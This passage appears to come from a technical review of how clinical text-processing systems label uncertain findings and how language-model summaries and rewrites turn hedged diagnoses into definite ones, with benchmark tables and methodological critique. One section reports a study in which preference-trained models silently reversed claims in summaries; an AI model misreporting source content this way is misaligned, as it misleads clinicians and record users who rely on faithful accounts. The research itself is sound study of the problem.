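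If a builder added "possible" to the cues of ConText, NegEx's successor, ConText would label the measured effusion "possible" too, because its cues apply to the rest of the sentence unless a termination term such as "but" intervenes. NegEx's cues reach only five words, so it would label the effusion correctly, but only because the doctor happened to write "at the right base". In "possible pneumonia with 2 cm effusion", the effusion would fall within those five words, and NegEx would label it "possible" as well.

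The builder could make "with" a termination term, but then the system would label the metastases in "possible lung cancer with metastases" as definite. A rule that looks only at what follows the cue would also mislabel "pneumonia possible", leaving the pneumonia at its default value of "present".

Shortening a cue's reach does not fix every scope error. *ClinicalBench* gives the example "edema, likely due to noncompliance", meaning that the patient's swelling probably comes from not following treatment. The doctor sees the swelling and doubts only its cause, but a cue-based classifier recorded the swelling itself as uncertain. Because "likely" is right next to "edema", a shorter reach would still include it. The cue list needs separate entries for "likely due to" and every similar phrase that doctors use.

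### Classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled. The builder marks one finding, and the classifier scores each status based on the surrounding words and picks the one with the highest score. It processes the example twice, once with "pneumonia" marked and once with "pleural effusion" marked. From enough labelled sentences, the classifier can learn that "possible" usually applies to the noun right after it, without anyone writing that rule.

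Classifiers often use only part of the text. AssertionDL, a small neural network tested in *Beyond Negation Detection*, uses the nine words before a finding and the fifteen after it, because that range held 95% of the relevant words in its data. In the example, "Possible" doesn't apply to "pleural effusion" and is ten words before it, just outside the range, so the network will probably label the effusion correctly. But the same limit will make it miss some hedges that do apply, such as a "possible" at the start of a long list of diagnoses.

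Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general language and trains it further on labelled examples. *Beyond Negation Detection*, by Kocaman and colleagues, does this with Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. The model received a definition of each status, the finding and the text around it, and wrote out a label. Giving it the whole document made the results worse, so they used two sentences on either side of the finding. That is easily enough for the example, but it would leave out a heading such as "Differential diagnosis" several lines above.

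A general model can label both findings in one answer when the prompt gives it the definitions and perhaps a few examples. No list or window determines which findings "possible" applies to, so the result depends on how well the model interprets the language and on how the prompt is worded. A current model would very likely label this line correctly. "Possible pneumonia and effusion" is harder, since two doctors might disagree about whether the effusion is in doubt. Examples in the prompt seem to help more than instructions to reason step by step. Across the 87 clinical tasks in *BRIDGE*, examples raised the average score of 91 of 95 models, while step-by-step prompting slightly improved only 11.

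### The i2b2 comparison

*Beyond Negation Detection* (March 2025) compares these methods on the 12,592 medical problems in the 2010 i2b2 test set. All seven researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells several of the systems compared.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of items given a label that fit it, and recall is the share of items fitting the label that get it.

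F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Overall | Possible | Present | Absent | Someone else | Hypothetical | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.962 | 0.759 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.943 | 0.911 | – |
| Classifier built on BioBERT | 0.957 | 0.787 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.590 |
| AssertionDL | 0.907 | 0.672 | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.761 | 0.599 |
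| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.901 | 0.692 | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 0.677 | – |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 0.839 | 0.659 | 0.882 | 0.788 | 0.737 | 0.617 | – |
| *Number of test items* | 12,592 | 652 | 8,622 | 2,594 | 131 | 445 | 148 |

BioBERT is a small language model trained on biomedical papers. A dash means the system has no separate score for that status. GPT-4o scored 0.901 overall but only 0.692 on "possible". OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several newer generations, so neither score reflects what a hospital could use today.

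The test may also have been unfair to GPT-4o. The licence for the i2b2 data forbids sending them to cloud services, so the researchers first disguised the personal details and medical terms. Their prompt told the model to choose "the most confident one" if several statuses applied. They presumably meant the status the model was surest of, but a model could read the phrase as an instruction to prefer definite labels.

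Cue rules from the same company scored 0.708 on "possible", slightly above GPT-4o. However, the row counts in the appendix indicate that the researchers tested these rules only on items that were absent, possible or about someone else, so the rules could not lose points for marking a definite finding as possible, the typical mistake of cue rules. The counts suggest the same problem with Microsoft's Azure service, which scored 0.583. NegEx's 0.897 seems to come from the 2,594 absent items alone.

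Even the best systems in the table score below 0.8 on "possible" and above 0.97 on "present" and "absent", so the weakness is not limited to one outdated model. Later direct tests found the same gap. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), a fine-tuned language model scored 0.96 on absent findings in radiology reports and 0.75 on uncertain ones. In a test by Du and colleagues, which had no level for "definitely present", Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.95 on absent findings and 0.67 on uncertain ones. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o labelled X-ray reports with 98% to 99% accuracy but found only some of the uncertain cases.

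Hedges are rarer than plain statements and negations, and their wording varies more, so a model is trained on fewer examples of each wording. The people who write the reference labels also disagree more often about hedges, and no model can score 1.0 against labels on which careful readers would differ.

### How a high score can hide every lost hedge

Only 652 of the 12,592 i2b2 test items, or 5.2%, are "possible". Imagine a system that labels every one of them "present" and makes no other mistake. Its accuracy is:

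(12,592 − 652) / 12,592 = 94.8%

The score for "present" barely reflects the lost hedges either. The imaginary system labels 9,274 items "present", and 8,622 of those labels are correct, so its precision is 0.930. Its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.964, above GPT-4o's 0.937. The overall column in the table averages the F1 scores, weighted by the number of items. The imaginary system scores 0.923 overall, so it would rank above GPT-4o despite losing every hedge in the data.

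Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each status with equal weight, falls to 0.83 for this system. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* (Jo, Park and Sim, 2026) reports both kinds of score for labelling CT reports from a hospital in Seoul as positive, negative or uncertain for the return of a cancer. On a mix of reports that imitated ordinary practice, where most are negative, simple cue rules reached 88.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.57, while the best trained model reached 92.6% and 0.81. Someone who saw only the accuracies might reasonably have chosen the rules because they need fewer resources.

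Evaluators can also hide the problem by leaving out uncertain cases. *GreenRFM* (2026) compares labels from Doubao, a ByteDance language model, with the official labels for a set of scans. The two sets agreed on 98% of labels with the uncertain class excluded and 29% with it included. Most of that drop may have little to do with hedges, since the official labels use a single value for both "uncertain" and "missing". But a reader who saw only the 98% would not know that the uncertain class existed.

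An F1 score for "possible" is better than an overall score, but it doesn't show whether a system tends to add hedges or lose them. A system that finds every hedge but wrongly hedges just as many other statements (precision 0.5, recall 1) has an F1 of 0.67, and so does a system that never adds a hedge but loses half of them (precision 1, recall 0.5). GPT-4o's 0.692 could come from either pattern or anything between them.

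What a buyer needs is one row of the confusion table, which counts how often the system gave each label to items of each true status. The collapse rate comes straight from that row:

collapse rate = "possible" items labelled "present" / all "possible" items

The opposite rate, the share of "present" items labelled "possible", measures over-hedging. A system should also show where it found the status. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), a labelling system for chest X-ray reports, uses a score that credits a finding only if the status is right and the quoted evidence is relevant and appears in the report.

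### Counting lost hedges

Few studies have published collapse rates for direct labelling, especially for the newest general models. *Automated classification of clinical T staging pulmonary oncology from chest CT reports* (Nishijima, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) provides one clear count. Its system uses Japanese CT reports to determine the size and local spread of lung tumours. A trained model extracts the findings and grades their certainty, then written rules determine whether the report supports a "definite" stage, an "uncertain" one or none.

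The system was 93% accurate on 165 test reports, but it labelled 5 of the 19 uncertain reports (26%) "definite". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 49%. The sample probably has a smaller share of uncertain reports than ordinary practice, because when a patient's last report lacked enough information, the researchers used a more informative one if they could find it.

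Most of these errors didn't come from misreading a hedge. In 13 of the 19 uncertain test reports, the radiologist had left out something that the staging rules require, such as the size of the solid part of a nodule. The system tended to use the nearest available number instead. Across the training and test sets, the system labeled 11 uncertain reports as definite, and Nishijima and colleagues trace only one of these errors to a misread expression of doubt, "There is a suspicion of infiltration, but it is unclear". A better language model at the reading step would therefore have prevented few of them. The rules that combine the findings also need a way to return "uncertain" when an input is missing.

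Systems can also reduce a range of scores to a single score. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) describes an openly available language model that fills in radiologists' ratings of brain shrinkage. If a report gave the rating as "1 to 2", the model most often recorded either 1 or 2. For yes/no findings, its main error was to confuse "missing" with an explicit "no", the same distinction that Murin's prompts drew inconsistently. Merging those two values raised balanced accuracy, which gives each value equal weight, by up to 14 points for findings that the reports often left out.

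### Counting added hedges

Cue-based systems often label too many statements as uncertain. *ClinicalBench* compares a classifier that uses 122 cue patterns with physicians' labels on 189 mentions. The classifier found all 15 mentions that physicians had labelled "possible" but gave the same label to about 15 others, so its precision for that label was 0.50. Of its 20 errors, 11 were on the 62 conditions that physicians considered present. The sample deliberately included many rare statuses, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary notes, where "possible" is much rarer.

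Cues such as "likely" triggered these 11 errors, and whether some of them count as errors depends on the labeling convention. A scheme without a "probable" value has to assign "likely" to another value. The physicians in *ClinicalBench* often treated it as present, and Nishijima and colleagues deliberately merged it into "definite". A system that labels it "possible" will look too cautious by either standard, though that label may be closer to what the doctor meant.

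Language models also over-hedge. In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (2026), a prompted model had to decide whether cancer had progressed after focused radiation treatment. This treatment leaves harmless changes that can grow on later scans. The prompt included instructions for handling these changes, but the model still tended to label them "Maybe" progression. The researchers attribute this to the model's sensitivity to uncertain language in the reports.

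Whether over-hedging is the safer error depends on how the record is used. An unnecessary "possible" on a follow-up list means someone spends a few minutes checking, but in a study that counts only established cases, it excludes a patient who has the condition.

### What happens in a new hospital

Scores can depend heavily on where the text comes from. Before hospitals began to use prompted language models, Casey, Davidson and colleagues tested four existing tools on Scottish brain scan reports (*Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, 2023). For strokes caused by a blocked vessel, the rule-based tool EdIE-R had a perfect F1 score in the regions where its developers built and tuned it, but its score fell to 0.89 and 0.91 in two other regions. The scores for ALARM+, a neural network, varied only from 0.86 to 0.88. EdIE-R also had an advantage because the annotators followed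 its developers' guidelines.

Hedges caused many of the false alarms. Annotators usually marked "This may be an old infarct" (an area of dead brain tissue) as no stroke, while the tools counted it as a stroke. Such phrases were more common in younger patients' reports. ALARM+ could label a sentence "uncertain", so Casey and colleagues scored it once with only "present" counted as a stroke and once with "uncertain" counted too. Among patients under 50, counting the uncertain sentences lowered its F1 from 0.92 to 0.80. The network's labels were the same both times, so the drop came entirely from counting "uncertain" as a stroke.

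*Contextual property detection in Dutch diagnosis descriptions for uncertainty, laterality and temporality* (Klappe, van Putten and colleagues, 2021) tests rules for interpreting the short descriptions that Dutch doctors attach to diagnosis codes. Recall for uncertainty was 99.1% in the hospital where the rules were developed. It was 86.3% on data from five hospitals, though precision hardly changed. Recall for "left" and "right" fell only from 100% to 99.7%. There are only a few ways to write "left", but each hospital expresses doubt in its own way, and when the rules lack a cue, a suspected disease looks like an established one.

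### Choosing a method

Cue rules take the least work to set up, and their mistakes are the easiest to explain. If "pneumonia possible" is labelled definite, a developer can find the missing cue and add it the same day. The rules suit text with a narrow vocabulary, such as one department's reports, and a builder can start without labelled data. But someone has to keep extending the lists, and a new cue can cause errors in sentences that the rules used to label correctly. The rules Jo and colleagues used marked every "rule out" as uncertain, even where the phrase only gave the reason for the scan.

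For a large archive with a stable set of labels, a small trained classifier is a strong choice. In tests by Kocaman and colleagues, NegEx labeled 100 items in 1 second and the BioBERT classifier in 5 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the fine-tuned Llama model took 294 seconds on a powerful graphics card. At those speeds, a million mentions would take the classifier about 14 hours and Llama 34 days. Better software would probably narrow the gap, since almost three seconds per item is slow for a model of Llama's size. But Llama scored only half a point higher overall, and the classifier scored higher on "possible".

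Classifiers need labelled examples, which are slow to produce. The physician who labelled reports for Jo and colleagues needed more than a week for 1,000, while the finished model processed as many in under ten minutes. Their best-known result, 97.3% agreement on cancer recurrence against 68.0% for the cue rules, warrants some caution. The same physician supplied the labels for training and the final test, and the researchers seem to have chosen the test reports by the model's predicted label. This kind of test measures how often a predicted label is right, but gives little information about how many hedges the model missed among the far more numerous reports it labelled negative. In cross-validation on reports from earlier rounds, which contained many positive and uncertain cases, the best model reached only 68.9%.

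Rare statuses are a problem for every method that learns from examples. The i2b2 test set has 148 "conditional" items, and no system in the comparison scored above 0.60 on them. A prompted general model needs no training examples, so it is the natural choice for a status that nobody has labelled before, such as "to be checked". The builder can also change a definition just by editing the prompt. The drawbacks are that the model is slower, requires a fee or a graphics card, and can give different results when the provider replaces it.

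General models are also the obvious candidates for unfamiliar kinds of text, because they were trained on much more than one hospital's notes, but that advantage needs testing on the text in question. John Snow Labs' specialised models score 0.86 on "possible" in general clinical notes, 0.77 in cancer notes and 0.52 in notes about menopause. A builder will learn more from testing a few hundred local statements, with enough "possible" ones to calculate a collapse rate, than from any published ranking.

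## How often models drop hedges when they summarise or rewrite first

Labelling systems often receive text that an AI wrote, such as a handoff summary, a plain-language version for the patient, or an AI scribe's draft note of a recorded consultation. If a model condensed the invented clinic note to "72F, fall, right basal pneumonia, CT for PE pending", even a perfect labelling system would record pneumonia as present, and checking that entry against the summary would reveal no error.

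### Clinical notes before and after

Du and colleagues measured this loss on 1,200 clinical documents, 200 each of six kinds, ranging from sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports to whole pathology reports. They used written rules to find 9,184 statements in which a cue such as "no", "likely" or "rule out" marks the status of a condition. For each document, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, then wrote a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

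The models left out many of the conditions. Of those they kept, 34% to 46% had the same status as in the source, 38% to 45% had lost their cue and read as definite, and about 2% became less certain. These percentages exclude the omitted conditions, so it helps to convert them into shares of all the conditions in the source.

| Out of 100 marked statements | Left out | Same status | Now definite | Other |
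|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 24 | 23 | 8 |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 23 | 19 | 8 |
| Summary, gpt-oss-120b | 47 | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 52 | 18 | 21 | 9 |

If a database is built from the rewritten text, the statements in the first column are missing from it, and those in the third column are collapses. Fewer than a quarter of the statements reach the extraction step with the status the doctor gave them. A prompt that forbade the models to turn hedged statements into definite ones helped, but even with it the models kept the right status for at most 62.5% of the conditions they mentioned.

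BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, would have missed these changes. The unprotected rewrites scored between 82% and 85%, and those made with the protective prompt scored at most 87%.

### How much of this is lost doubt

The table probably doesn't describe hedges very well. Of the 9,184 statements, 3,233 (35%) are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt, and Du and colleagues give no separate rewriting results for them. That leaves a lot of room. Take Gemini's summaries, which preserved the status of 45.6% of the conditions they kept, and suppose that they kept negations and hedges equally often. If every negation came through correctly, the share of hedges that did so is

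(45.6 − 35.2) / 64.8 = 16%

If no negation came through correctly, it is 70% (45.6 / 64.8). Neither extreme is likely, but the published figures are consistent with any value between them.

The scoring of reworded cues matters just as much. The paper explains how the researchers searched each output for the condition, using exact words, variant forms and links to a medical vocabulary, but not how they decided the condition's status when the model had reworded its cue. If they looked only for the cues on their own list, a patient version that reads "you do not have pneumonia" would count as a definite claim that the patient has it, because it names the condition without a listed cue. "We can't tell yet whether this is pneumonia" would be counted the same way. This would affect the patient versions most, because they are meant to replace clinical phrases with everyday ones.

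The paper also has smaller problems. The shares for "same status", "definite", "partly more certain" and "less certain" add up to only 84% to 93% of the conditions kept, and the paper does not account for the rest. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the rule-made labels and found 82% correct, so a faithful rewrite will sometimes conflict with a wrong label. The full cue list puts "possible" and "could be" in two different levels. It also puts "suspicious for" under "possible", while the summary of the scheme puts it under "probable".

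Still, faulty scoring alone probably doesn't explain a loss of hedges this large and one-sided. The protective prompt also reduced the share of definite rewrites for every model and task, which would be very unlikely if the models had already been keeping every hedge. However, the study can't show how often models rewrote "possible" as a definite claim.

### Small shifts and large ones

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, instead of cue lists. They gave it a source sentence and its rewrite, without revealing which was which, and asked which one expressed its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers treated a pair as unchanged if one answer favoured the source and the other favoured the rewrite.

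To validate the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. They agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's answers correlated with the group average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more human rater, though a single rater is not very reliable on this task.

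Five models each paraphrased 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. A classifier had picked half of the X-ray sentences as uncertain. The models also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of The New York Times and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that the judge found more certain or less certain than the source.

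| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, and on the X-ray sentences Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. Models generally raised the certainty of the least certain X-ray sentences in 25% to 30% of cases, and lowered the certainty of the most certain ones in under 16%.

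Many of these shifts would not change a database entry. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the range for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. The label set determines which shifts matter. One model turned "concerning for pneumonia" into "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". That moves the statement up one level on a five-level scale, but it stays "possible" if that is the only uncertain value. Another model turned a heart outline that "appears top normal in size" into a heart that "is a normal size", which removes the doubt under any label set.

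The judge also raises some false alarms. In an early trial on 100 pairs that the researchers had constructed to be equally certain, it reported a difference in certainty in 13. GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% on simplified X-ray sentences is no higher than this false-alarm rate. In one published example, the source warned that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite described it as "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid". The judge scored the rewrite as clearly more certain, though a coder would leave the question open in both cases. An older classifier found changes in only 6% to 13% of the X-ray paraphrases. It probably misses some, since it had trouble detecting increases in certainty in the researchers' tests, but nearly all the changes it did find were increases.

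### Rewriting a rewrite

Hospital text often passes through several versions, such as a draft, a signed note and a discharge summary. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but in the X-ray sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain barely changed. In one chain, tiny effusions that "could be" there became effusions that "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks harmless on its own, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one could pass all of them.

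The researchers suggest that the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose, with 4.8 hedging words per 100 compared with 1.5 in the scientific findings. They had chosen half of the X-ray sentences because they expressed uncertainty, so ordinary reports might show less of this effect.

Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. On X-ray paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of sentences, hardly fewer than the much smaller Haiku. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 18.6% and GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%, each somewhat fewer than a smaller model in the same family, but the mid-sized GPT-5.4 mini changed the fewest, at 11.1%. In news rewriting, Opus changed the certainty of more than half of the findings, though its rate was 19 percentage points lower than Haiku's. Belem and colleagues ran these tests between March and May 2026, so later models may behave differently.

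Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, does not reliably prevent distortion either. Setting it to zero increased distortion by 9% to 20% in these tests, mostly upwards. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found the opposite for a related error in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 AI summaries with their sources and looked for conclusions that had become too broad, such as a result about the patients in a trial being applied to patients in general. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. The studies used different models and counted different errors, so both results may well be right. Du and colleagues used a temperature of zero throughout and still found that hedges were lost.

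### What doctors change in AI drafts

AI scribes work from speech, and spoken doubt seems especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summarising transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. Doctors also use many conversational hedges when they think aloud in front of a patient.

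No large public set of consultations includes both the recording and the draft, but doctors' corrections offer some indirect evidence. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with signed notes across 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics that used two commercial scribes. Software matched sentences in each draft with those in the final note, isolated the words that clinicians had replaced, and searched the old and new wording for 536 hedging terms.

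| Hedging terms in the replaced wording | Sections |
|---|---|
| None before or after | 52,920 |
| Only after the edit | 4,803 |
| Only before the edit | 3,135 |
| Both before and after | 1,953 |

Clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it, and the number of hedging terms in the replaced wording rose from 6,990 to 10,381. These counts alone don't show that the scribes' drafts were too certain or that clinicians were restoring missing uncertainty.

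The clinicians used more hedging terms because they wrote more text, which undermines that inference. In the sections with at least one hedging term, the replaced wording grew from an average of 12.75 words to 19.80. The rate of hedging barely changed, from 5.5 terms per 100 words before the edits to 5.3 after them. Across all sections, including those with no hedging term, the rate was 2.9 before and 3.0 after.

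The word list is also a problem because it includes "or" and "if", which usually have nothing to do with doubt about a diagnosis. A doctor who adds "no fever or chills" is counted as adding a hedging term. One of the two words appears in eight of the ten most common substitutions. The researchers scored the direction of each edit and found that 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. But the list has 386 terms that count towards uncertainty and only 46 that count towards certainty, so longer text will tend to look less certain whatever the doctor meant.

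Two of the ten most common substitutions made the text less certain. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times and to "possible" 20 times, and no change in the other direction made the top ten. These 91 edits are few across 62,811 sections, and some may not be corrections. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they hedge partly for legal protection, so a doctor may have softened a draft that matched what was said in the room.

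The comparison also leaves out most of the editing. Clinicians deleted 216,199 draft sentences and inserted 165,939 new ones, but reworded only 52,542. The new sentences contained 77,981 hedging terms, but the paper gives no count for the deleted ones, so readers can't calculate the net change. Either way, a signed note is very different from its draft, and a record coded from the draft will miss the clinician's corrections.

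### Why the rates are so far apart

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Marked conditions, including negations, that the rewrite kept | 38–45% became definite |
| Belem and colleagues, single sentences | Any change in certainty | 12.5–75% changed |
| Belem and colleagues, news style | Clear changes only | 4–16% changed |
| Belem and colleagues, whole X-ray reports | Any change in certainty, over all matched sentences | 2–5% changed |
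| Zhou and colleagues | Note sections where the new wording had a hedging term and the old had none | 8% of sections |

The row for whole X-ray reports covers the task most like ordinary clinical use, but its low rates are shares of all sentences, including ones such as "The right lung is clear", which give a model little opportunity to add certainty. Models raised the certainty of 1.4% to 3.3% of all sentences. If one in six sentences were hedged and all the changes fell on those, the rate among hedged sentences would be six times as high, between about 8% and 20%. These rates were also harder to measure, because the judge first had to find the matching sentence in the rewrite, and the researchers have not validated that step against human readers.

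How often models drop hedges also depends on how much freedom the task gives them. To write a handoff summary, a model has to select and merge statements from a document that may run to thousands of words, while a one-sentence paraphrase involves only one claim. Du and colleagues also prioritised documents with many levels of uncertainty, which are harder than the average note.

These results are consistent with models dropping the hedge from about 10% to about 40% of the hedged clinical statements they keep in a rewrite. The research doesn't support a narrower range, so the rate for a particular system has to be measured on local notes.

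### Why models drop hedges

Hedges are easy to cut when space is short because the sentence still makes sense without them. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Explicit, Not Longer*, using the short notes that AI agents store as memory. When a model could use a sentence or two to compress a single note, it kept the hedge, and the stored version was longer than the original. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, it left out about half of the claims that had a hedge in brackets, stated 28% as facts without the hedge, and kept the hedge in 21%.

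Lack of space doesn't fully explain why models drop hedges. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty, but even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised the certainty of 45% to 55%. Kwon found that padding a note with neutral words did not protect its hedge, whereas writing the source and the degree of certainty on labelled lines raised survival by about 15 points on both models tested. Both were Claude models, and Kwon wrote all the claims, but the result suggests that a model under pressure to shorten text is more likely to keep a hedge that looks like content than one that looks like phrasing.

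The style of the target text can affect whether hedges survive. When asked for journalism, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced "provide evidence that" with "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the voice of the original paper and distorted less. The evidence on plain language for patients is mixed. Rewriting in plain language did worse than summarising for all three models in the study by Du and colleagues, but simplifying X-ray sentences distorted certainty less than paraphrasing them for four of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested. The prompts may explain the second result, because the simplifying prompt told the model to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, while the paraphrasing prompt contained no such instruction. Plain language can still include hedges, as in "you may have pneumonia".

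Du and colleagues suggest that models learned the habit from training text in which people had already simplified hedges away. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work showing that human writers do this, with about 30% of scientific findings becoming stronger as they passed through press releases and news. But models seem to distort more than people do, which copying alone wouldn't explain. By the same judge, human-written news stories changed the certainty of 23.9% of the findings, against 44% to 75% for the models. The journalists may have known more about each study than its one-sentence finding, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee made a closer comparison, between expert and AI summaries of the same medical articles, and found that the odds of an over-broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries.

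That points to the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to give answers that people prefer. Belem and colleagues cite question-answering research in which human preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that preference training can make summaries less faithful. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other a claim it would reject. For Tulu-3 70B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions, summaries of the two kinds of document differed in faithfulness by 4 percentage points before preference training and 31 points after it. On safety-related topics, the trained model often reversed the rejected claim without indicating the change.

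This mechanism probably has little to do with "possible pneumonia", because it depends on the model having a firm belief that conflicts with the text, and a model has no such belief about an individual patient's lung. On subjective topics, where the models had no firm belief, at least 87% of summaries were faithful under a plain prompt. Belem and colleagues also checked whether models strengthened the findings they agreed with, and found no meaningful correlation. Preference training could still encourage a decisive style in general. Running the X-ray sentences through versions of an open model from before and after that training would test this directly.

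### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

Models drop hedges mainly for reasons other than misunderstanding them. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 statements and asked for the level of uncertainty in each, it chose correctly among five levels 78.4% of the time. But in its own rewrites, under the ordinary prompt, it preserved the status of only 39% to 46% of the conditions it included. Du and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise uncertainty but gives it low priority when the task is to be brief and fluent. The results from the protective prompt support this conclusion, because the prompt raised the share of statements with the right status by 7 to 19 percentage points without teaching the models anything about medical language.

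The gap is probably smaller than the difference between those percentages. In the direct test, the model received a short snippet with the condition already picked out, and the prompt defined each level. The model answered with a label, whereas scoring the rewrites required interpreting reworded hedges. The number of statements did not explain the gap, at least on a small scale, since accuracy stayed at 80% to 82% when the model labelled up to five at once. A fairer comparison would have people read the rewrites of the same 500 statements and judge the status of each.

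Even if the gap is smaller, a clinic that wants both a summary and a record should make each from the original. A model that labels the original note has to assign a status to every condition, while a model that summarises it can leave the status out and still complete its task. If the original no longer exists, for example because the clinic deletes its recordings after the draft is ready, the record should name the AI draft as its source, so that later users know that "present" may have been "possible" when the doctor said it.

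## Allegations, denials and reported beliefs

Filing "alleged" under "possible" to keep a list of labels short merges two different meanings. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" thinks the evidence leaves the question open. "Alleged" attributes the claim to someone else, who may be certain of it, while the writer may believe it, doubt it or have no opinion. A sentence can also express both attribution and doubt, as in "she thinks he may have taken it".

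### The missing $400

Consider an invented workplace report:

> The cash drawer was $400 short when the shop closed on Friday. Ms. Abel alleges that Mr. Brandt took the money. Mr. Brandt denies it. Mr. Cole says he was told that Mr. Brandt opened the drawer after closing time.

Suppose an extraction system has to enter an event type, the person responsible, an amount and a date.

| Event | Person responsible | Amount | Date |
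|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Brandt | $400 | November 13, 2026 |

This entry lists Brandt as a thief based only on one colleague's allegation. The system had no field for "alleges", and it dropped the denial because denials weren't on its list of events. It also turned "took" into "theft", although Brandt could have taken the cash to the bank. Requiring the system to quote its evidence wouldn't catch the error unless the quotation had to start at "Ms. Abel alleges", because the words "Mr. Brandt took the money" do appear in the report.

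A system designed for clinical notes could make the opposite mistake and record that Brandt did not take the money, because it treats "denies" as a sign of absence.

A correct record keeps each person's position separate.

| Statement | Whose claim | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The drawer was $400 short | Report's writer | Asserts |
| Brandt took the money | Abel | Asserts |
| Brandt took the money | Brandt | Denies |
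| Brandt took the money | Report's writer | No view given |
| Brandt opened the drawer after closing time | Unnamed person, through Cole | Asserts |

The record also needs a field for any finding, set to "none" for now. If a manager later decides that Brandt took the money, that field should give the manager's name, the date and the standard of proof, and Abel's and Brandt's rows should stay unchanged. A single status such as "disputed" would be accurate, but it would not show who made the accusation and who denied it.

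### Labels that belong to a source

In linguistics, an event's factuality is the status that a text gives it. FactBank (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009), a collection of labelled news text, ties each factuality label to a source, so one event can have several labels. Murzaku and Rambow (2025) illustrate this in *Zero-Shot Belief* with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer presents it as fact that Trurit said this. The phasing out itself is true according to Trurit but unknown according to the writer.

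The reporting verb largely determines who is committed to the truth of a reported event. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) describes DeFacto, a program built by Saurí and Pustejovsky. For each verb that introduces a new source, DeFacto's word list gives the factual status that the source and the writer each assign to the event. In "Abel alleges that Brandt took the money", the event is true for Abel and unknown for the writer, whereas "Abel discovered that Brandt took the money" commits both to its truth. DeFacto also records when each source took its position, which would matter if Abel withdrew the accusation.

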